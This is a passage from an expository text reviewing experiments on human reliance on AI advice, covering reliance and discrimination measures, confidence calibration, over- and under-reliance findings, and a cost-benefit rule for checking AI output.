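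Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a way to separate reluctance from judgment. They define a person's reliance level as the chance of choosing the AI's answer when the two answers differ:

$$\gamma = \Pr(\text{final answer} = \text{AI's answer} \mid \text{AI's answer} \neq \text{own answer})$$

They then compare the person's score, $B$, with three others. The baseline, $R_0$, is the better of always following the AI and never following it. The benchmark, $R$, is the score of an ideal chooser who makes the best use of the available information. The last, $R^m$, belongs to an ideal chooser who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did, but can pick the occasions. The gap between the person and the benchmark then splits in two:

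$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{R - R_0} \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{R - R_0}$$

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, while discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong questions. Dividing each loss by $R - R_0$ gives it as a fraction of the most that anyone could gain by choosing case by case.

In the housing example, $R_0$ is 80 and, if the ideal chooser can always tell who is right, $R$ is 90. The student followed the chatbot on 30 of the 40 disagreements, rightly in 24 cases and wrongly in six. The ideal chooser also follows it 30 times, so the student's reliance level is perfect and the whole loss of 12 points comes from poor discrimination. A classmate starts with the same answers, accepts 21 of the good corrections and keeps 7 of the disputed right answers.

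| | Times followed, out of 40 | Score | Points lost to reliance level | Points lost to discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow | 40 | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| Never follow | 0 | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Student | 30 | 78 | 0 | 12 |
| Classmate | 24 | 78 | 6 | 6 |
| Perfect selection | 30 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

The student and the classmate have the same score but different problems. The classmate doesn't follow the chatbot often enough and might benefit from learning how accurate it is. The student needs to get better at spotting which of the chatbot's answers are wrong.

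Suppose the classmate overruled the chatbot whenever its answer seemed odd. In the disputed cases, seven of the chatbot's ten wrong answers seemed odd, compared with nine of its 30 right ones, so oddness was a useful sign of error. But the chatbot was still right on nine of the 16 odd answers, and by overruling all 16 the classmate scored two points lower than by copying the chatbot. It would have been better to look up the odd answers than to overrule them.

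These results also depend on what the ideal chooser can know. If nothing about the questions or answers revealed the chatbot's mistakes, the benchmark would fall from 90 to 80, and the ideal chooser would follow the chatbot all 40 times. The student, who followed it 30 times, would be relying on it too little. Picking 30 disagreements at random would score 75 on average, so the student, at 78, must have noticed some sign of the chatbot's mistakes. Guo and colleagues can't observe exactly what information a case contains, so they make an upper and a lower estimate of the benchmark. For the upper estimate, they assume the right choice can be known in every case. For the lower one, they group similar cases and find the best choice for each group.

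They reanalyzed three earlier experiments this way. In one, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal chooser gained very little from having the human answers as well. In another, on law school admission questions, the original researchers had suggested that people relied on the AI too much when it gave explanations. People did follow it more than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found something similar in 2026.

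In that experiment, explanations raised the rate of appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, but people got no better at telling right advice from wrong.

The third experiment asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some gave their own prediction before they saw the AI's, and others saw the AI's prediction along with the question. The original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that people who answered first came closer to the right level of reliance, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow the AI. If so, asking people to answer first, as most of these experiments do, changes the behavior being measured. Most people don't write down their own answer before opening a chatbot, so they may rely on it differently from the participants.

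### Why the AI in experiments is so often wrong

The student's RSR of 40% is based on only ten questions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. With a more accurate chatbot, there would be even fewer cases where the student was right and the chatbot was wrong, so RSR gets harder to measure as AI improves.

Experimenters deal with this by giving people an AI that makes more mistakes. Schemmer and colleagues' system was 86% accurate on hotel reviews, but they showed participants a selection on which it was right only half the time. Yazan and colleagues also had their chatbot answer half the questions wrongly. This gives researchers enough errors to study, but it also makes caution look better than it would be in practice. Suppose Schemmer and colleagues' participants had seen the AI at its usual accuracy and switched to its answer as often as they did in the study. If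 their errors were unrelated to the AI's, they would have scored about 65%, while copying its every answer would have scored 86%. They might have switched more often with a better AI, but they had little chance to learn how good it was, since they got feedback on only two practice reviews.

### What a confidence score should do

People could choose better if an AI indicated which of its answers were doubtful. Researchers judge such confidence scores on two qualities. Calibration error is the gap between how confident a system is and how often it is right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

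$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. Discrimination is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. A common measure, used by Steyvers and colleagues, pairs right answers with wrong ones and takes the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher score, counting ties as half.

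Three imaginary chatbots, each right on 80 answers out of 100, show how the two can come apart.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on every answer | 0 points | 50% |
| 96% on 50 answers (48 right), 64% on the other 50 (32 right) | 0 points | 75% |
| 99% on the 80 right answers, 90% on the 20 wrong ones | 19 points | 100% |

The first chatbot's scores are accurate but useless for choosing between its answers. The third is badly overconfident, but a user who had learned from enough results that "90%" meant "wrong" could use it perfectly. The second is probably the most useful to someone new to it, who can take its numbers at face value. A student who is right 60% of the time should favor its 64% answers over their own, unless they have a particular reason to be sure of theirs.

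In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to good and bad confidence scores. They gave 184 adults 20 difficult logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle alone, saw a simulated AI's advice labeled with high, medium or low confidence, and answered again. The AI was right on half the puzzles, while people in a pilot study had solved about 26% by themselves.

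The researchers called a label calibrated if the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and misleading if it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. Eight puzzles had calibrated labels, seven had misleading ones, and on the remaining five the AI expressed medium confidence. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with calibrated labels and by only 2 on those with misleading labels.

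Misleading labels led to both kinds of mistake. People gave up right answers more readily when the AI was confidently wrong, and they rejected right advice that came with low confidence. The second effect was much larger. The researchers' index of clinging to a wrong answer is above 1 when people keep their wrong answers more often than they accept the AI's right ones. It was 0.54 with calibrated labels and 6.29 with misleading ones. Accuracy may have held up on the misleading puzzles because most people had few right answers to lose.

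This result is weaker evidence about calibration than it seems, because calibration is a property of a whole set of scores rather than a single answer. Fregosi and colleagues varied something closer to discrimination, since their calibrated labels simply pointed toward the right choice. Every participant also saw both kinds of label from the same AI. Eight of its 15 high or low labels pointed toward the right choice and seven toward the wrong one, so the labels were almost useless overall, but people followed them anyway. The experiment is good evidence that people act on how confident an AI sounds, but it can't show how well they would do after weeks with a system whose scores were reliable. The two sets of labels also went with different puzzles, which may account for some of the difference.

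Participants rated the AI's advice as more useful when it was labeled high confidence (2.48 out of 4) than when it was labeled low confidence (1.87). Whether the label was calibrated made much less difference (2.21 against 2.09). A company that designed its confidence scores to please users would have a reason to make them too high.

### Work without an answer key

All these measures require someone to know the right answer, which can be difficult even for plain facts. One of Yazan and colleagues' questions asked which country has the most forest per person, and the correct answer changed from Suriname to Guyana after the experiment. The farmland memo has no answer key. Some of it depends on values, such as how many lost jobs the farmland is worth, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. Neither of Schemmer and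 colleagues' ratios can be calculated for such a question.

The measures also assume that people accept or reject advice whole. According to *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026), a student and a chatbot produce text together over many turns, with no separate recommendation to accept or reject. Some researchers instead measure how much of the final text came from the AI. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) counts runs of words, for example ten in a row, that also appear in the AI's suggestions, leaving out any that the user typed first. A second version looks for passages with similar meaning, to catch paraphrases. Looking beyond exact copies matters because suggestions can influence the wording, structure and sentiment of people's writing even when people copy nothing, an effect that *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026)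 addresses.

Measures of overlap show how much a writer took from the AI, but not whether it was worth taking. A student who rewords a false causal claim from the AI will have a low overlap, at least when overlap is measured by shared words. Counting edits, which made Ben look more careful than Ana, has the same weakness.

Another approach is to plant flaws in the AI's advice and see whether people notice them. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) had people plan events such as a camping trip and a staff retreat, with optional advice from GPT-4. The researchers had removed one key step from each AI plan. People who used the advice wrote more detailed plans but often didn't notice the missing step. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants listed alternative uses for something and could copy from 20 AI suggestions,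 ten of which were impossible. The researchers counted how many impossible uses each person submitted.

In open-ended work, planted flaws can reveal when someone relies too much on AI, but relying too little is much harder to identify. A person who ignores a good suggestion for the camping trip may have thought of a better one, or may just prefer a different kind of trip.

Chatbots can also change the question a person is trying to answer. Lee and Yu's chatbot asked questions partly meant to make students reconsider their ideas. Suppose a chatbot asks the planning student whether the county wants to protect farmland or farming, since land can stay unbuilt while the farms on it close. The student rewrites the memo around farming. The student had never considered that question, so there is no first answer to compare with the second. The change might improve the memo more than correcting any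 fact would, or it might lead the student away from what the county asked for.

*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) argues that accuracy and calibration are necessary but don't capture how people come to defer to an AI over the course of an exchange. It proposes also examining whether users have what they need to inspect an output, contest it or hold back from relying on it. For the memo, that could mean asking whether the student noticed that the question had changed and could explain why to the supervisor. The result would be a description of where the student's reliance was and wasn't justified, rather than a single score such as 78 out of 100.

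## When people accept wrong answers and reject right ones

The planning student scored 78 on the housing questions with help from a chatbot that would have scored 80 alone, which is a fairly typical result. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

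When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination of the two beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. A person made the final decision in over 95% of these cases, so in a task with a fixed set of answers, anyone could have matched the AI by copying it. People who did worse than the AI must have rejected its right answers more often than they caught its wrong ones. The older research is therefore mostly evidence that people rely too little on an AI that is better than they are.

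Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when an AI is wrong. They cite an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

Most of the AI in that analysis was not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyze 420 papers on generative AI, and found the same pattern. People did 0.53 standard deviations better with AI than without it. But in the minority of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people using AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, so the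 data probably contain some errors.

People in most of the older experiments also had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzes the same research and reports that most experimenters never told participants whether their answers were right. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in the experiments that gave this feedback, though the evidence is tentative.

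### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

More recent experiments have found people making the opposite mistake. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

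In three preregistered experiments, 1,372 people gave 9,593 answers. In the first, 359 people worked on seven puzzles in a university laboratory. About a third worked alone, and the rest could choose to use a chatbot (GPT-4o) shown next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

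The table shows the percentage of puzzles people solved in the first and third experiments. The columns for right and wrong AI include puzzles on which people had the chatbot but didn't open it.

| | Alone | AI right | AI wrong | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 | 25 | 14 |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 | 26 | 12 |
| Third, with payment and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 | 17 | 19 |

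In the first experiment, people opened the chatbot on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The 80% somewhat overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answer was also the one most people think of first, and some would have given it anyway. But the chatbot's mistakes could affect only people who opened it, so a loss of 14 points across all the puzzles means a loss of about 27 points on the puzzles where they used it. People who would have given the wrong answer anyway can't account for this large loss.

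Having the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 on a scale of 0 to 100. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not noticeably less confident.

Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which, as they use the term, people keep reasoning for themselves. Across the three experiments, when people opened the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer in 73% of cases, which Shaw and Nave counted as surrender. In another 20%, people rejected its answer and solved the puzzle, which Shaw and Nave counted as offloading. But they recorded people's answers, not how much thought went into them, so a person who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing would count as having surrendered. The 73% figure is therefore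 closer to a measure of overreliance than of surrender.

The second experiment limited about half of its 485 participants to 30 seconds per puzzle. On the one puzzle each person did without AI, accuracy was 33% with the time limit and 47% without it. Under the time limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71% of the puzzles when it was right and 12% when it was wrong. The limit seems to have made people worse at solving puzzles but no more trusting of the chatbot, since they did not open it more often or follow more of its wrong answers.

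In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the others rejected 20%. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A general warning about AI errors might not achieve this. Because participants received payment and feedback together, we can't tell which of them helped.

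Payment and feedback didn't reduce the harm from the chatbot's mistakes, though. They improved people's unaided accuracy so much that a wrong answer from the chatbot lowered their accuracy by 19 points, compared with 12 points for the others. Each person did only one puzzle alone, so the difference between the two drops is uncertain. But people who could see that the chatbot was often wrong still accepted 58% of its wrong answers.

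### Giving up "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured how often people declined to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people rarely write about online and a chatbot that nearly always got them wrong. Participants could leave any question blank or say that they didn't know.

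In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the chatbot declined 6%. In a repeat with saved wrong answers from the same chatbot, the figures were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments also tested whether money made a difference. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

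| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, confidence ratings | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| AI on request, reminders of the payment rule | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI answer shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
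| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the three groups with no money at stake, 27.5% of answers were correct without AI and 9.2% with it. The chatbot led people to give wrong answers both to questions they would otherwise have left blank and to questions they would have got right.

When no money is at stake, people have little reason to decline to answer, because a wrong guess costs them nothing and the chatbot gives them something to type. The fall from 44% to 3% is therefore less worrying than it sounds. The results with money at stake are more informative, because under that payment rule it pays to answer only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the experiment with reminders, people without AI were right on 46% of the questions they answered, fairly close to that threshold, and lost about 3 cents on average over the six questions. People with AI were right on only 17% of those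 they answered and lost about 36 cents.

With money at stake, people asked the chatbot about an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got more of the six right. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but found no sign that it did. They conclude that people with AI can still decline, but are less willing to.

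Only one experiment measured confidence. Without AI or money at stake, people's average confidence was 29.6 out of 100, close to the 28% of answers they got right. With AI and still no money at stake, average confidence was 75.9, but only 10% of answers were right. With money at stake, AI nearly doubled average confidence, from 37.7 to 73.5.

Advice can have this effect on more open-ended work too. When Colombatto and colleagues let 200 people choose whether to get AI advice on planning events, those who asked for it tended to have less confidence in themselves and more in the AI. In a second study, they randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not, and receiving it raised confidence in both the AI and themselves. Advice can therefore relieve the doubt that led someone to ask for it, even when it leaves out a key step, as it did for these plans. Some of the extra confidence may have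 been justified, since the people who received advice also made more detailed plans.

### Fact-checkers who trusted themselves too much

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave AI too little weight. They asked 1,501 Americans to each judge whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of the chance that each statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates and made sure participants understood this. Participants could search the web, earned money for accuracy and saw the correct answer after each statement.

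The participants classified 73.5% of the statements correctly, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI. But they did much better than the AI on some statements and much worse on others. When the AI's estimate was 50%, so that copying it was no better than tossing a coin, they were right 62% of the time. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have scored higher by copying it.

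People might give an AI too little weight because they underrate the AI or because they overrate their own information. To separate these, the researchers estimated how people combined the two. A simple version of the model uses odds, which are the chance that a statement is true divided by the chance that it is false:

$$\text{final odds} = (\text{AI's odds})^{b} \times (\text{own odds})^{c}$$

If the two sources are independent and a statement is as likely to be true as false beforehand, an ideal reasoner has $b = 1$ and $c = 1$. The fact-checkers had $b = 0.8$ and $c = 1.6$, so they gave the AI slightly too little weight and themselves far too much. In an earlier study of professional radiologists, the values were 0.26 and 0.87, so the radiologists gave their own information about the right weight and largely ignored the AI.

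Suppose the AI estimates an 80% chance that a statement is true, which is odds of 4 to 1. The table shows what each kind of person would conclude with no information of their own, and with information of their own that points to a 30% chance.

| | No information of their own | Own information points to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal reasoner | 80% | 63% |
| Fact-checker | 75% | 44% |
| Radiologist | 59% | 41% |

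In the last column, the fact-checker and the radiologist both wrongly conclude that the statement is probably false, but for different reasons. With no information of their own, the fact-checker ends up close to the AI's estimate, while the radiologist stays close to 50%.

Correcting the fact-checkers' overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would have added only 0.1. True statements made up 29% of those they rated as definitely false. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. This is a guess based on two studies of very different tasks. The model also assumes that all the fact-checkers combined information in the same way.

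The fact-checkers spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI put the chance at 50%. Saving that effort made sense only if they then accepted the AI's rating, but they often overruled it after doing less research. Those who had looked nothing up were the most overconfident. The reduced effort made the fact-checkers' own information only slightly less accurate, so it did much less harm than the excessive weight they gave that information.

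In a second round, the researchers let the AI decide the statements it was fairly sure about and left the rest to people. This raised accuracy to 74.9%, from 72.3% when people decided everything with the AI's help. Showing people the AI's estimates for the statements left to them made almost no difference.

### How both patterns can hold

The model for the fact-checkers helps explain why people in the other experiments accepted so many wrong answers. Few people remember what color a team wore in a film they saw years ago, so they were close to the case where a person has no information of their own, and there even an overconfident person nearly accepts the AI's view. The fact-checkers could search the web and form an opinion, which they overrated. In the puzzles, people's first idea was often the same as the chatbot's wrong answer, so giving too much weight to their own idea would have made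 them more likely to accept the chatbot's mistake.

The form of the advice may matter too. The fact-checkers saw a percentage and had to decide what to do with it, while the other participants got a ready-made answer they could type in. None of these experiments compared the two forms directly.

The experiments also differed in which mistakes they could reveal. Marcoccia and colleagues used a chatbot that was almost always wrong, so rejecting its answer was almost never a mistake. The fact-checkers' AI was usually right when it was confident, so the main mistake people could make on those statements was to reject its advice. Shaw and Nave's first experiment could reveal both kinds of mistake, and people made both. They followed most of the wrong answers they saw. They also solved only 71% of the puzzles where the chatbot would have given them the right answer, largely because they left it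 closed on nearly half of them.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier evidence that experts tend to reject good advice and novices tend to accept bad advice. One study it cites found that experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore a correct AI, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more easily misled by an incorrect one.

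In an experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, people made a series of personal finance decisions with AI advice that was always sound, and never learned whether their decisions were right. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted less of the advice as the experiment went on. When the AI gave advice on only some of the decisions, chosen at random, these people accepted more of the advice they got, while those who felt less knowledgeable tended to accept less. The researchers think confident people get tired of weighing every piece of advice against their own opinion. If so, people can start rejecting good advice without having seen any bad advice.

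The same person can make both mistakes in one afternoon. The planning student, who grew up in the county, might reject the chatbot's correct figure for how much farmland the county has lost because it seems too high. The student might then accept the chatbot's faulty statistical test because they don't know what the test should look like.

### When it is reasonable to defer

Many people would object that these experiments make relying on AI look worse than it is. Shaw and Nave had to give GPT-4o secret instructions to make it fail. Marcoccia and colleagues looked for questions their chatbot would get wrong, and some stronger models they tried often answered all but the hardest question correctly. It makes sense to believe a source that is usually right, even though anyone who does so will sometimes be wrong.

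The puzzle results can be used to test this objection. In the first experiment, having the chatbot raised accuracy by about 25 points when it was right and lowered it by about 14 when it was wrong. If a chatbot is right a share $q$ of the time, and people use it just as these participants did, their average gain in percentage points is

$$25q - 14(1 - q)$$

The gain in accuracy from having the chatbot is positive whenever the chatbot is right more than about 36% of the time. If it were right 95% of the time, people would gain about 23 points. In the experiment it was wrong about half the time, and having it still raised average accuracy from 46% to about 51%. The behavior that Shaw and Nave call surrender therefore helped people slightly on average, and it would help them a great deal with an ordinary chatbot.

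Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may even be the best policy when a system is statistically superior. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave also says that a good AI system helps people when it is right and doesn't harm them when it is wrong. People could fully achieve this reasonable goal only by recognizing every wrong answer. Until they can, people who benefit from a system's right answers will also suffer some harm from its wrong ones.

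Rejecting good advice also reduces accuracy more as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol with web search on 5,000 of their statements, and it classified 86.4% correctly. They estimate that people who saw its assessments and made the final decision would classify only 83.0% correctly if they responded to the percentages as participants did in 2024. With GPT-4o, people who saw the AI's assessments had been roughly as accurate as the AI.

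Whether it is reasonable to defer to a chatbot depends on what a person has reason to expect from it. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their results can't reflect sensible delegation, because the chatbot was usually wrong. This doesn't follow, because participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the chatbot would fail, and they had no feedback to reveal it. Someone who has found chatbots reliable about films has a good reason to believe one about a uniform, even if the answer turns out to be wrong. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people give up "I don't know" as readily when the AI is usually right.

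A defender of these experiments can reply that deferring to AI settles only which answer is the best guess. People must also decide how sure to be and whether to answer at all. Suppose a right answer gains $G$, a wrong one loses $L$, and declining gains nothing. It is worth answering only if the chance of being right is above

$$\frac{L}{G + L}$$

Suppose a chatbot gives the planning student a figure for job losses, and it is right about such figures 85% of the time. In a class discussion, a wrong figure might do about as much harm as a right one does good, so the threshold is 50% and the student should mention the figure. In the memo to the county board, a wrong figure might do ten times as much harm as a right one does good, so the threshold is 91%. Unless the student can check the figure, they should write in the memo that the number of lost jobs is unknown. The chatbot's figure is the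 student's best guess in both cases, but someone who no longer considers saying "I don't know" would put it in the memo too.

The evidence on confidence partly supports this reply. People who defer sensibly should be about as confident as their source is reliable. In the first puzzle experiment, the confidence of people without AI already exceeded their accuracy by about 20 points, and AI widened the gap to about 26. In the third, where people rated each answer before any feedback, they were as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. The gap was far larger in the film experiment, but those participants had no way to learn how unreliable their chatbot was. The objection about bad luck therefore applies to their confidence too.

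The evidence on withholding judgment is harder to interpret, because overconfidence alone may explain it. With money at stake, people with AI rated their confidence at about 74 out of 100. If they really thought they had a 74% chance of being right, they were correct to answer, since the threshold for answering was 50%. They were too sure, but they may have been as willing as ever to decline when they felt unsure. An experiment could test this by making a wrong answer cost nine times as much as a right one earns, which raises the threshold to 90%. If people who were 74% sure still answered, AI would have affected their willingness to decline as well as their confidence.

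## Checking AI output

Someone who doubts an AI's answer can check it before deciding whether to use it or admit that they don't know. The planning student can look up the county's employment figures before the memo goes to the board. But nobody has time to check everything, so the student needs a way to decide which checks are worth making.

### When a check pays

Let $e$ be the chance that an output contains an error, $d$ the chance that a check would find it, $L$ the loss the error would cause and $c$ the cost of the check. The check pays when

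$$e \times d \times L > c$$

Suppose there is a 5% chance that an AI's analysis contains an error that would waste ten hours of work, and a check would find 60% of such errors. The check then saves an average of $0.05 \times 0.60 \times 10 = 0.3$ hours, or 18 minutes. If the AI improves and the chance of such an error falls to 1%, the same check saves an average of 3.6 minutes.

The table applies the rule to the paragraph on house prices in the farmland memo, with invented figures.

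| Check | Chance of error | Chance of finding it | Loss | Worth | Takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up whether the cited study exists | 2% | 95% | 20 hours | 23 minutes | 1 minute |
| Read the study to see if it supports the claim | 10% | 80% | 10 hours | 48 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Reread the AI's paragraph | 10% | 10% | 10 hours | 6 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Proofread the commas | 50% | 90% | 1 minute | 27 seconds | 5 minutes |

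Rereading the paragraph is worthwhile because it takes little time, but it would miss nine out of ten misreported findings. A student who has reread it carefully may feel that they have checked it and skip the most useful check, which is opening the study.

### Rare errors

When an AI's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, it is often right to stop checking, because a ten-minute check that was clearly worthwhile at 5% is no longer worth the time. But this assumes that a check is still as likely to catch an error when there is one, and that an error does no more harm than before. Both may change as AI improves.

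As models improve, obvious mistakes tend to disappear first. Mollick found that a recent model's remaining weak spots were seldom plain mistakes or made-up facts. If the remaining errors are so subtle that the check finds only 20% of them, the check is worth just over a minute.

People also find it hard to keep looking carefully for something that almost never turns up. If 5% of outputs contain an error and a person detects 60% of those errors, checking ten outputs a week will catch one about every three weeks. If the error rate is 1% and the person detects 20%, they will catch about one a year. At that rate they get very little practice at recognizing errors, and each uneventful week makes checking seem more like a waste of time.

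People may also give a better AI more important work. If errors become five times rarer but each does five times as much damage, checking is worth as much as before. At a 1% error rate, a 20-minute check that catches 60% of errors is worth doing only if an error would do more harm than losing about 56 hours. The planning student could reasonably skip this check for a class exercise but do it for a figure that might decide the county's vote.

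### Explanations, sources and contradictions

The chance of finding an error depends partly on what comes with the answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, a preregistered experiment with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Before answering each one, they saw an answer from an AI that was right half the time. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

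| What came with the answer | Participants correct when AI was right | Participants correct when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% |
| Explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Sources | 73% | 32% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 23% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. When people got both explanations and sources, they rejected only slightly more wrong answers than when they got neither.

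People caught the most errors with sources alone. By these figures, though, they would get more answers right with both an explanation and sources than with sources alone if the AI were right more than about 57% of the time. They would miss more of its errors but reject fewer of its right answers.

People opened a source in only 26% of the cases where they had any, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. Those who did spent about two minutes on the question instead of one. When Theta was wrong, they gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who didn't open a source. The 37% is discouraging because the sources were real and mostly accurate. Since people chose whether to click, the links may not account for the whole difference.

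People who opened a source also got better results when Theta was right (82% against 75%), probably because the source reassured some who would otherwise have rejected the answer. The rule for when a check is worthwhile leaves out this benefit. Someone who tends to disbelieve AI can benefit from checking even if the AI is almost never wrong.

Readers can catch some errors without consulting a source. Theta wrongly answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Dividing these gives Brazil roughly half the total, which disproves the answer. Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves like this. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues didn't plan the contradictions, and three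 questions are too few to rule out that those questions were easier to doubt.

### Who checks

Under the rule, people should check some answers and not others. Most of the 199 people in Yazan and colleagues' experiment checked either everything or nothing. A chatbot answered six questions, and a button next to each answer opened a web search. A browser extension recorded the pages participants visited. Eighty-two people looked at ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Participants were no more likely to look when the chatbot was wrong.

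Afterward, 115 people said they checked only under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. But the extension recorded only 54 who visited websites for some questions and not others. Treating every question the same way made some sense, because each paid the same ten pence, so no error cost more than another. Still, people could have spent more effort on the answers they doubted. The sample may also be unusual, since most people who started the survey quit when they learned they had to install the extension.

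People who visited more websites were no more accurate. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which online sources conflict, and took the chatbot's wrong answers from misleading search results. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, but a later study of Asian elephants became more famous. Many websites give elephants as the answer, so someone who checked the chatbot's wrong answer could easily find a page that supported it.

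A check can find an error only if it doesn't repeat the error, and a second AI may repeat it. If two AI systems trained on the same websites share seven out of ten of their errors, comparing their answers will reveal at most the other three. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate overall, but the difference was clear only when the first chatbot was right.

Asking the same chatbot again is an even weaker check. People who trusted chatbots more did this more often and checked other sources less. People also agreed with more of the chatbot's wrong answers when it was friendly and used emojis, though only seven mentioned its warmth when explaining how they decided whom to believe.

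Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of overreliance in people's mouse and keyboard activity. Their 77 participants ranked items for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarized a scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot gave them plausible false information and defended it if they objected. The researchers grouped similar stretches of activity and compared them with how much the false information had affected each person's work.

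| Task | Signs of high overreliance | Signs of low overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Trip planning | Five or six copy-and-paste actions a minute, often of whole paragraphs | One to three a minute, sometimes with edits afterward |
| Article summary and trip planning | None found at the start | Reading the task closely before turning to the chatbot |
| Survival ranking | Going back to the chatbot for each item | Reading its answer, then ranking the items alone |
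| Article summary | Scrolling roughly to a place and pasting long passages | Going to particular words and changing them |
| Survival ranking | A long pause, a question to the chatbot, then acceptance of its answer | None found |

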